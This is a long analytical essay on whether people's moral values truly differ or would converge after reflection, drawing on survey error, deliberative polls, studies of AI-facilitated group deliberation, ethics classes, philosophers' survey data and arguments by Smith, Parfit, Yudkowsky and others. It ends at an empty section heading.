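Unstable answers inflate apparent disagreement more on yes-or-no questions where almost everyone agrees. Suppose each person has a 14% chance of giving different answers on two occasions. If everyone has the same stable view and is equally prone to error, two different people will also appear to disagree 14% of the time. But if stable views are evenly divided, two random people will disagree 50% of the time with or without the errors, because the errors hide as many disagreements as they create.

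The correction removes only errors that differ from one occasion to the next. A question's wording can influence a person the same way each time, for instance by describing a choice by the lives it saves or the deaths it causes. If this influence is equal for everyone, it shifts the average answer without changing the spread, but if it is stronger for some people, the result will look like a stable difference in values. To measure such effects, researchers need to show the same people more than one wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, because earlier experiments had shown each wording to different people.

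The correction also fails to remove stable factual errors. If Daniel has believed for twenty years that legal euthanasia leads to abuse, his answer will be as steady as one based on a deep conviction about human life. The correction also treats a sincere change of mind as an error, and it removes too little if people repeat answers they remember. To make such repetition less likely, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, varied the order of the details and swapped the patients' positions.

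### Misjudging opponents

Mistaken beliefs about other people's values affect how divided people think they are, but they don't directly affect survey results, because surveys ask people about their own values. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024), in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, asked American Democrats and Republicans about acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as embezzlement and child pornography.

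A sample of 700 people guessed on average that 22.8% of their political opponents found such acts acceptable. The real figure was below 5% for both parties, according to the researchers' summary in Scientific American. Participants also guessed too high for their own party, at 13.2%, perhaps because people tend to overestimate small percentages. The gap between the two guesses, nearly 10 percentage points, is a better measure of how much worse they thought of their opponents than of their own party.

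Some participants may have exaggerated to insult the other party. To test this, Puryear and colleagues offered half of them a 50-cent bonus for guesses within 5% of the true figure. The bonus lowered guesses about opponents by only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. However, such a small bonus may not have mattered much.

Telling people about one opponent's moral views worked better. In another experiment, 326 people expected to chat online with a political opponent. Some first learned that this opponent condemned six plainly wrong acts. They then guessed that 8.5% of the opposing party accepted such acts, while people who learned nothing about the opponent guessed 15.4%. Learning that the opponent condemned just one such act did not lower the guesses. Puryear and colleagues did not test how long the improvement lasts, and they note that corrections of other political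 misperceptions have sometimes faded.

People misjudge their political opponents' values, and not only about plain wrongs. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* found that liberals and conservatives do have different moral aims but exaggerate the difference. They underestimate how far the other side shares their values, and they overestimate how extreme typical members of their own side are. People can also misjudge what the other side thinks of their own side. In *Asymmetric Moral Metaperceptions*, liberals underestimated how much conservatives credit them with "binding" values, such as loyalty and respect for authority, while conservatives overestimated how much liberals credit them with "individualizing" values, such as care and fairness.

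Buterbaugh, Ng and Gawronski (2026) surveyed 455 people for *Double Standards and Moral Misperceptions Among Political Partisans*. Both Democrats and Republicans saw the other party's supporters as more spiteful and more willing to support political violence and undemocratic candidates. But *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports that partisans doubt their opponents' intelligence more than their morality. Someone who thinks opponents are stupid may still believe they want much the same things.

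### Alexander's argument

In his 2018 essay "Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental", the American blogger Scott Alexander argued that people are too quick to explain disagreement by different values. One of his examples was the hijackers of 11 September 2001. He wrote that he might have wanted to attack too if he had believed that their version of Islam was literally true, that the West was destroying it, and that a spectacular attack would start a worldwide uprising. He claimed only that the hijackers' actions didn't prove that their values differed from his.

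He then considered people who state their values openly. Some Americans say that their government should never spend money on foreigners, but support sending rescuers to Japan after a tsunami. Others say that foreigners and compatriots count equally, but hardly any want to move the budget for poor Americans' health care to clinics in Africa, where the money would go much further. Alexander concluded that almost everyone has some sympathy for both principles, and that most people's views lie on a continuum, with very few at the consistent extremes.

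In Alexander's account, people extract principles from a jumble of feelings. Imagine two men who each care more about their wives than about strangers and who each give a little to charity in Africa. One sees the charity as his real commitment and concludes that everyone counts equally. The other sees his marriage as his real commitment and concludes that those closest to us count most. They profess opposite principles, although they feel and act much the same. Alexander added that American opinion on immigration had changed greatly within about ten years, for political convenience rather than philosophical reasons. In a follow-up essay, *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), he described value differences as rules of thumb that had hardened differently in different people.

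*Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, a later reply, puts even more weight on facts. It compares two polls of Republicans from shortly before an American attack on Iran. In one, only 23% favoured an attack. In the other, which asked them to assume a fact about Iran's nuclear programme, only 27% were opposed. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because people who don't favour an attack may be undecided rather than opposed. Still, it suggests that many Republicans would have answered differently if their belief about the bomb had changed.

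The reply then raises a problem for its own view. If people refuse to reconsider a belief because they would lose friends or peace of mind, the refusal may itself be a value. It usually isn't one in the sense used here, because people's values are what they would care about after learning the facts, even if they are reluctant to learn them.

A stronger reply to Alexander is that inconsistent values can still differ, and careful thought might increase the difference. The two husbands are alike now because neither follows his principle very far. If each made his other judgments fit his principle, one might give most of his income to strangers and the other might give them nothing. Reflection could also lead both to the same compromise, so their present similarity doesn't show where they would end up. Changes in opinion on immigration are weak evidence too, because people can change their minds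 about a policy without changing what they want for its own sake.

Alexander accepted that some differences are fundamental. He and a former girlfriend agreed on about 99% of political and social questions. But she thought it obvious that creating additional happy people is morally good, and he thought it obvious that it isn't. They argued about it perhaps a dozen times and came to understand each other better, but got no closer to agreement.

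### Agreement that hides a difference

People's values can also look more similar than they are, as they did in the survey answers about equality. Ruth and Daniel might both call fairness extremely important, but Ruth means that everyone should have a similar share, while Daniel means that people should keep what they earn. Philosophers who have studied justice for years disagree in much the same way about what it requires.

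Factual beliefs can hide a difference as well as create one. Suppose Ruth supports foreign aid because she cares equally about people everywhere, while Daniel supports it only because he thinks it prevents wars that would reach his own country. If Daniel learned that aid has no such effect, he would stop supporting it, and he and Ruth would then disagree.

Some differences in values stay hidden because they never come up in ordinary politics. Alexander considers himself an environmentalist, but he would let half of all species go extinct in exchange for something useful, as long as they were obscure snails, sponges and the like. This horrifies other environmentalists he knows, including some who agree with him on every political issue that people debate.

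## What happens when people deliberate

Nobody can observe considered values directly, so the closest available evidence comes from people who have received good information about a question, argued about it with people who disagree, or studied moral questions for a living. If careful thought makes people's values more alike, these people should disagree with each other less than they did before, or less than everyone else does.

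People can change their opinions without converging. Suppose Ruth and Daniel rate the legalisation of euthanasia from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and Ruth answers 8 and Daniel 3. If a weekend of discussion raises both answers by one point, the average rises but they are still five points apart. They converge only if the gap shrinks, as it would if Ruth moved to 7 and Daniel to 4. In a large group, convergence means that the variance of the answers falls.

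### How a deliberative poll works

The American political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, ordinary polls capture surface impressions of sound bites and headlines, because people have little reason to study most issues.

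The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite its members to spend a weekend together. Participants receive a briefing on the arguments for each side, which advisers with opposing views have checked for balance. They discuss the issues in small, randomly assigned groups, each with a moderator trained not to reveal any opinion. Between these discussions they question panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the same questionnaire again. Where possible, a control group also answers it both times, without reading the briefing or joining the discussions, so that researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from the effects of the news or of answering twice.

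The design also limits pressure to conform. Nobody votes in front of the others, the final answers are confidential, and the groups don't have to reach a joint decision. Citizens' assemblies, by contrast, usually meet over several weekends to agree on a recommendation. Members may support a recommendation as a reasonable compromise while still disagreeing about the issue, so deliberative polls are the better test of convergence.

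### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters gathered in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group of 844. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy on a scale from 0 to 10.

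Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, most Democrats and most Republicans who took a position were on opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party gave the most extreme answer on their side. After the weekend, the party averages were closer on 22 of the 26, and on 20 the change was statistically significant compared with the control group. The average gap between the parties across all 26 fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, so roughly three quarters of it remained.

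| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Continue protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
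| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Both parties moved in the same direction in every row of this table. The gap narrowed on refugees because Republicans moved further, and on the minimum wage because Democrats did. The gap hardly changed on the trade agreement, but Fishkin and colleagues still counted this as depolarisation because both parties ended up in favour. The gap grew slightly on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarised proposals.

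A smaller gap between parties usually means a smaller variance between people, but not always. If the two parties are equally large,

total variance = average variance within parties + (gap)² / 4

On refugees, the variance between party averages fell from 3.5 to 1.4. The total variance among party supporters therefore fell by about 2.2, unless supporters of the same party came to disagree more with each other. We can't tell from the party averages whether they did.

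In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about individuals. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants who started out more conservative tended to move left, and more liberal ones tended to move right. Some of this would happen without any discussion, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. But the control group's scores changed very little, so the weekend probably did bring people's views on these policies closer together.

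During the weekend, the average score on immigration moved 1.17 points to the left, but ten months later it was only 0.34 points from where it started. On foreign policy, 0.16 points of a 1.00-point shift remained, and on the economy, where participants had moved right, 0.07 points of a 0.53-point shift remained. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on these scores seems to have disappeared.

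Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to measure what people think while the arguments are fresh. Participants had also gone home to a bitter election campaign and their usual news sources, so their opinions at the end of the weekend may have been closer to their considered opinions than what they thought ten months later. But a person who has reached reflective equilibrium should be able to remember why they changed their mind, and a weekend doesn't seem to be enough for that.

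Some of the movement may also have come from friendliness. Each party's supporters rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale after the weekend, and people who like each other may be more willing to give way. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may also be unusually open to persuasion, and a control group can't show how people less willing to attend would have responded.

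The main limitation here is that the questions were about policies. Democrats who became less supportive of the more ambitious economic proposals worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on regions with different conditions. Someone can accept both points and still care about poor workers as much as before. So the shifts are mainly evidence that information and argument reduce derived disagreement, and they don't show how much fundamental disagreement there is.

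### Measuring convergence directly

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured the variance between individuals in two large online deliberative polls run with Meta. The organisers randomly assigned people to deliberate or to join a control group. The 2022 poll covered 32 countries and asked 71 questions about safety in virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants and a control group of 6,101. The 2023 poll covered four countries and asked 44 questions about generative AI, with 1,529 participants and a control group of 1,094.

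The control groups only answered the same questionnaire twice, but their variance still fell on nearly every question, typically by 6.8% in 2022 and 5.8% in 2023. Researchers without a control group could easily mistake this fall for an effect of discussion. Among those who deliberated, variance typically fell by 4.0% in 2022, less than in the control group, and by 9.3% in 2023, more than in the control group. The change also differed much more between questions than it did in the control groups. Variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 4 of the 44 in 2023.

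Even the better of these results is small. A 9.3% fall in variance reduces the typical distance between two people by about 5%, because distance is proportional to the square root of variance. The distance shrank by about 3% in the control group, so the 2023 discussions brought people only about 2% closer than answering twice would have.

Goyal and colleagues also asked whether deliberation changed who agreed with whom. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of participants whose order stayed the same from before to after, minus the share whose order reversed. The share that kept its order is therefore (1 + τ)/2. In 2022, τ was 0.248 for those who deliberated and 0.296 for the control group. If Ruth and Daniel had been two random participants, whoever was more in favour at first would have had a 62% chance of still being more in favour after deliberating, compared with 65% without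 deliberation.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that this extra reshuffling reflects genuine reconsideration, but it could also come from new uncertainty about an unfamiliar subject. In the control group, 65% of pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected if people's second answers had nothing to do with their first. This suggests that few people had firm opinions about virtual worlds to begin with. Deliberation might affect decades-old convictions differently.

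Goyal and colleagues studied a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements by whether they supported the proposal under discussion. Groups that heard more support moved further towards the proposal, including members who hadn't spoken about it. A group whose average statement was halfway between neutral and supportive moved about 0.8 points further in favour, on a scale from 0 to 10, than a group whose average statement was neutral. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples or anecdotes. This event had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour because the briefing had already persuaded them. But if hearing others speak does change minds, the result of a person's deliberation depends partly on which group they join, which is an example of what Yudkowsky calls spread.

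In *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a group of like-minded people tends to end up with a more extreme version of the view it started with, because its members hear mostly arguments for that view and want to fit in. This effect is known as "group polarization". Deliberative polls counteract it with mixed groups and balanced briefings. A review of eighty papers, cited by Goyal and colleagues, found that about half reported more polarisation after deliberation and half reported less. People mostly discuss politics with those who share their views, so ordinary discussion is probably worse at producing agreement than a well-run deliberative poll suggests.

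### Machines as mediators

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes experiments with 5,734 participants on the Habermas Machine, which uses language models to help small groups find agreement. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts many possible joint statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the likely winner of a vote. The members criticise this statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

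People can approve a joint statement without agreeing with each other, since the statement may leave out whatever divides them. But *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants' own views also changed, leaving the groups less divided on the issue than before. In a representative British sample, separate groups moved in the same direction on certain topics, which suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on who is in the group.

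A second experiment came closer to testing values because it asked people which causes deserved money. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 people into groups of three and gave them a real budget of $7,200 to divide among charities for causes such as crisis relief, global health and conservation. Each person privately proposed a division before and after a five-minute online chat. A language model facilitated most of the chats.

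The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because the median agreement score was already 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. But Parisi and colleagues had told participants that groups with more agreement would have more say over where the money went, so someone who still preferred a different charity had a reason to report the group's division of the money instead of their own.

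The facilitators changed some of the averages, evidently without bringing group members any closer together. With one type of facilitator, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without one. Transcripts suggest that facilitators made unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

People's answers to policy questions depend on predictions as well as values, and they don't have to act on those answers. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying a moral choice that people make every day. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control group, the ethics of giving to charity. Students read an article on their topic,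 could watch a video about it, and then discussed it for 50 minutes in a group led by a teaching assistant.

The researchers then examined what the students bought on campus. In the group that had studied meat, the proportion of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the control group it stayed at 52%. According to *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, an early report of the results in Daily Nous, the meat group's proportion showed no sign of rising again during the two months of monitoring. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

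The lesson clearly changed the students' average view, but it increased disagreement among them. It persuaded some students of a minority view and didn't change the others' minds. If 29% of a group agree with a statement and the rest don't, two members chosen at random will disagree 41% of the time. If 43% agree, they will disagree 49% of the time.

Disagreement can rise on the way to agreement, because a view that spreads from a minority to nearly everyone must at some point divide people evenly. Further study might persuade the remaining students, in which case disagreement would peak when half the students held the view and then fall, or it might persuade only those already inclined to care about animals, in which case the division would remain. We can't tell from a single lesson which would happen.

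What persuaded the students is also unclear. Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel suspects social influence mattered most, since classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned being vegetarian. He thinks the video may have had an emotional effect and rational argument probably mattered least, though his two co-authors give argument a bigger role. The psychologist Nina Strohminger, who wasn't involved in the study, warned that another nudge might reverse the change.

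Social influence isn't always a distortion, however. A student who learns that a classmate lives comfortably without meat has a relevant fact about how hard it would be to give up. The video may likewise have led students to imagine suffering that they already knew about. Brandt couldn't test the effect of this in his interviews with the Hopi.

Jalil and colleagues also found in 2020 that students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer taught 730 students in three more classes. All read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. Students again ate less meat afterwards. These experiments make it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but they too mainly measure averages.

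### What philosophers think

Philosophers have spent far longer on moral questions than students in a 50-minute class. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers survey. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 took part. The survey had 100 questions, and respondents could accept a view, lean towards it, choose several views, reject them all or say that the question was unclear.

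Asked about the three main theories of ethics, 37% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person. The figure was 32% for deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and 31% for consequentialism, which judges acts by their results alone. Asked about eating animals in ordinary circumstances, 48% thought it permissible, 27% thought it wrong but thought it permissible to eat products such as milk and eggs, and 18% thought both wrong.

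Philosophers are divided almost evenly over eating meat, so two of them chosen at random would disagree about half the time. The students in the control group were less divided, although their question was about factory farming. Philosophers have debated the ethics of eating meat intensively since Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. If the arguments were strong enough to persuade almost everyone who studied them, one side would probably have a clearer majority by now.

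The survey recorded philosophers' views only once, so it can't show whether they disagreed more before they studied philosophy. Fewer than a quarter of those invited replied, and people who become philosophers may differ from others to begin with. Most philosophers specialise in something other than ethics, and some who answered the question about meat may have thought about it no more than their students have.

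The split over ethical theory is an even less direct measure of values. A consequentialist and a deontologist may want the same world and disagree only about what a person may do to bring it about. Most deontologists think five deaths are worse than one, but they may still refuse to kill one person to save five. The question about animals has more to do with what people value, because it depends partly on whose suffering counts. But two philosophers who agree about whose suffering counts may still disagree about whether one customer's choice affects a farm.

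Training doesn't seem to make philosophers' judgments more stable either. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. Most people accept switching and reject pushing. But people who consider the pushing case first are more likely to treat the two cases alike.

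The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It also influenced whether they later endorsed general principles, such as the principle that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and consider different versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effect, and the effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on that issue.

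Order effects count against treating a philosopher's answer on a given day as a considered value, but they explain only a small part of the disagreement. Suppose that half of philosophers see the cases in one order and 60% of them endorse a principle, while the other half see the reverse order and 45% endorse it. The order then accounts for only about 2% of the variance in their answers, and the rest is variance among philosophers who saw the cases in the same order.

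Over a career, though, a philosopher meets thousands of arguments in an order that depends largely on teachers, colleagues and chance. If early arguments affect how people judge later ones, many small effects could add up to a large difference in the principles they accept. Two philosophers who disagree might each have accepted the other's view if they had read the same books in a different order.

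## Whether ideal reflection would bring people together

A weekend of discussion, or even a career in philosophy, involves far less reflection than the definition of considered values requires. To say where such reflection would lead people, philosophers have to argue from history, biology, or what reasoning requires.

Most of their arguments come from the dispute over moral realism. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines moral realism by three claims: moral judgments are true or false, at least some of them are true, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions, attitudes or practices. For a realist, cruelty would still be wrong even if everyone came to approve of it. Moral antirealists reject at least one of the three claims. Some are subjectivists, who think that what is good relative to a person depends on what that person prefers or would prefer after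 ideal reflection.

Whether moral truths exist does not settle whether people would converge. People could fail to find such truths, or find and ignore them. They could also converge without any such truths, because human minds are alike.

### Smith's argument from past agreement

The philosopher Michael Smith gave a well-known argument for convergence in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. It has three steps:

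1. When people argue about morality, they tend to agree in the end, as they largely have about slavery, women's rights and democracy.
2. The best explanation is that argument leads them towards moral truths that anyone can reach by reasoning.
3. So fully rational people would agree about morality and want the same things.

Smith considered a person fully rational if they have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberate correctly, and have made their desires as coherent as possible. Such a person's desires are close to what this account calls considered values.

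Smith didn't expect rational people to share a favourite drink. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains why using the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he ever came to like it, so his dislike was only a taste. His opposition to cruelty was an ideal, because he opposed being cruel even if he came to want to be. People who differ only in their tastes can want the same world, one where each of them gets the drink they like. To converge in Smith's sense, people would have to share all their ideals and also agree about which preferences are merely tastes. They now disagree about which are tastes, since some people treat dressing fashionably as one, while others want to dress well even if they stop caring about it.

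Michael Huemer, another realist, strengthened the historical part of the argument in 2016 by pointing out that many societies turned against slavery, torture and colonial rule and gave women the vote within the same few centuries. He thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if each change had a separate, accidental cause.

### Conformity, conquest and economic success

Sobel replied that the historical record supports Smith only if it contains cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. The difference in culture matters because people who share words such as "cruel" and "brave" already agree about a good deal, and argument may only help them notice that agreement.

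Agreement often has other causes. In a 1936 experiment that Hassan describes, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their judgments of its movement differed widely at first, but converged once they had to describe it to the rest of a group. Hassan suspects they were afraid of standing out, and people have more reason to fear that when the judgment is a moral one, because they could seem wicked.

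Rulers have also changed people's morals with force or money. From the 7th century, Islamic states protected non-Muslims who paid a special tax, which gave them a financial reason to convert. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many countries abolished slavery under British pressure, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war.

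A third possibility is economic selection, in which liberal and egalitarian views spread along with wealth because societies that hold them may do better in an industrial economy. This answers Huemer better than a list of separate accidents does, because one economic cause could push many societies in the same direction on many issues. It would also give no reason to expect further convergence if the economy changed, as in the future Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind, where AI has left human labour with no economic value.

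Argument may still have had some effect. British pressure helps to explain why other countries gave up slavery, but not why so many people in Britain had turned against it. But nobody has separated the effect of good arguments from the effects of power, money and the wish to fit in, which is a difficulty for Smith. His first step is also less secure than it looks, given how far national averages on some moral questions have moved apart since 1981.

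The issues on which people have converged may be unusual too. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that victims of discrimination could protest, strike and persuade others. Chickens and people who never come to exist can't do any of this. So even if argument did end slavery, we can't infer that it would settle which creatures count morally or how many people there should be.

### Parfit's hope

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "we cannot yet predict whether, as in Mathematics, we will all reach agreement," because belief in God had long prevented the free development of moral reasoning and non-religious ethics had barely begun. Smith quoted this with approval, but Sobel noticed that it undermines the argument from history. If religious authority produced much of past agreement, that agreement is poor evidence of what secular reasoning would produce.

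In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit tried to show that three rival moral theories, in their best versions, lead to the same principles. The central argument starts from an idea of Immanuel Kant's:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for all people to accept.
2. Everyone could rationally choose the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.
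3. There are no other principles that everyone could rationally choose.
4. So everyone ought to follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

The argument began with Kant, but its conclusion is a form of consequentialism. Parfit added that these are also the principles nobody could reasonably reject, which is Scanlon's test of right and wrong. He said the defenders of the three theories had been "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

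Critics can dispute the claim that everyone could rationally choose the principles that make things go best. Such a principle might require a mother to let her own child die to save several strangers, and she may have strong reasons to refuse it. Parfit thought that either choice would be rational, because she would also have strong enough impartial reasons to accept the principle, but someone who gives family more weight will disagree.

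The three theories also leave out a serious contender, act consequentialism, which judges each act directly by its results. *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics* (2020) describes it as the dominant theory of Parfit's own earlier book.

A successful argument would still leave people with very different values, because it leaves open which outcomes are best. Moore and the hedonist could both accept Parfit's conclusion, but Moore would then follow the principles that lead to a world with knowledge and love in it, while the hedonist would follow the ones that lead to the most pleasure. Parfit (2017) wrote in *Responses* that truths about relative value are often indeterminate or imprecise. Two people could therefore know every moral truth and still rank some worlds differently without either being mistaken.

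### A shared human nature

Another argument for convergence starts from biology. Its best-known popular statement is Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008):

1. A complex adaptation, such as a wing, depends on many genes that work together.
2. A gene that helps only in combination with another gene has little advantage until the other gene is common.
3. So in a species that reproduces sexually, nearly every member has all the complex adaptations.
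4. The machinery of human thought and emotion consists of complex adaptations, so nearly everyone has the same machinery.

If an adaptation needs six genes and 10% of the population carries each one independently, only one individual in a million (0.1⁶) has all six. The genes almost never produce their joint benefit, so selection hardly favours them. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes where selection pushed males and females in opposite directions. As evidence for the conclusion, he cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known culture, such as humour, promises and sexual jealousy.

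Concluding from this that people share values requires assuming that minds with the same machinery would reach the same values after reflection. Yudkowsky didn't claim this in the essay. When a commenter guessed that he was preparing an argument for a common human morality, he replied that he wasn't.

Other commenters attacked the biology. Some genetic variants are useful only while they are rare, so selection keeps them in only part of the population. Personality might vary for this reason. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a reply on the same website, reports the view that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects, even if there hasn't been time for complex new ones to evolve. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had argued in *On Universality and Uniqueness* that evolution produces both a universal human nature and the genetic differences that make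 each person unique.

Even if the biology is right, the added step about values could be wrong. In Yudkowsky's comparison, all birds of a species have wings, but some have slightly smoother feathers. Similarly, Ruth and Daniel may both feel sympathy and disgust, but Ruth's sympathy may be stronger and Daniel's disgust harder to overcome. If their considered values depend on how they settle conflicts between such feelings, a modest difference in strength could lead them to different values. People with the same emotions can also feel them about different things. The Hopi children who played roughly with birds presumably had the same capacity for sympathy as Brandt, who was troubled by the game.

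Biology gives good reason to think that people's values resemble each other more than they would resemble an alien's. But an alien is a very distant point of comparison, so people's values could still differ greatly from one another.

### Coherent people with alien aims

Opponents of convergence often imagine people who make no mistakes of fact or logic but still want appalling or bizarre things. Parfit described a man who cares about his pleasures and pains like anyone else, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Gibbard imagined a version of the emperor Caligula who is perfectly coherent, has thought everything through, and wants only to make others suffer.

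Parfit considered the man's indifference irrational. The American philosopher Sharon Street disagreed in a 2009 paper on what she called "ideally coherent eccentrics". She held that an agent's reasons depend on "his or her particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points", as quoted by the philosopher Kenneth Walden. On this view, if the man can remain indifferent coherently and with full awareness, he has not overlooked any reason.

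*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, discusses a version of the case in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the agony he has arranged. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, which makes it less obvious that he is coherent. Caligula is a clearer case because he never regrets anything.

These characters are a serious problem for Smith, who needed every possible rational being to converge. He thought that if only the people who happen to exist agreed, their agreement would be an accident, and morality wouldn't be objective. Sobel remarked that if agreement among existing people were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters. But when we compare the values of living people, accidental agreement still counts. It would be enough if everyone alive happened to start with values close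 enough to everyone else's, and nobody alive is known to be indifferent to future Tuesdays. The imaginary characters show that facts and logic don't guarantee convergence, but they leave open how far actual people would converge.

Smith's own later example, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), is closer to real life. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Singer and Scanlon. Each works towards reflective equilibrium, considers the other's premises and finds satisfying grounds to reject them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, and Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who wants people to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

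Smith's original argument works only if at least one of them reasoned badly. To say which one, we would need to know whose premises deserved belief. We can't define the right premises as the ones ideal reasoners would converge on, because the argument was supposed to show that ideal reasoners converge. In 1994 Smith blamed such disagreements on groupthink or arrogance. He now accepts that he couldn't define either without assuming the answer, and he calls this attempt to vindicate morality a failure.

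Smith still seeks an objective basis for morality, and now tries to derive moral obligations from what it is to be an agent rather than from anyone's moral opinions. If he succeeds, Shinger and Shcanlon will have a common standard, but his argument will persuade only readers who accept his account of an ideal agent.

### Reflection as a random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the similarity of people's present values is little evidence that they would agree after ideal reflection, because people have done so little reflecting. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres must still be close together, but if they each walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. They picture moral reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of possible views, which tends to separate people who began with similar views.

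A simple model shows what this picture depends on. Suppose that a person's view is a point on a line, and that each round of reflection moves it by a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². If two people start a distance D₀ apart and move independently, then after t rounds the expected value of their squared distance D² is

E[D²] = D₀² + 2σ²t

If D₀ and σ are both 1, the typical distance after 100 rounds is √201, or about 14. Reflection has moved them far apart.

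But Ruth and Daniel would be considering many of the same arguments, and some of these might appeal to both. Suppose that each round also moves every person a fraction k of the way towards a shared point. In the long run, the expected squared distance then settles at

E[D²] = 2σ² / (1 − (1 − k)²)

With σ = 1 and k = 0.1, the typical distance settles at about 3.2, wherever the two people began. Reflection therefore separates people who began 1 unit apart and brings people who began 20 units apart much closer. So randomness alone doesn't imply that people would keep drifting apart. The outcome depends on the strength of the common pull relative to the effects of chance, and nobody has measured either over long reflection. In the large online polls, variance fell on some questions and rose on others, but the polls were far too short to show where the distance would settle.

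### Free parameters

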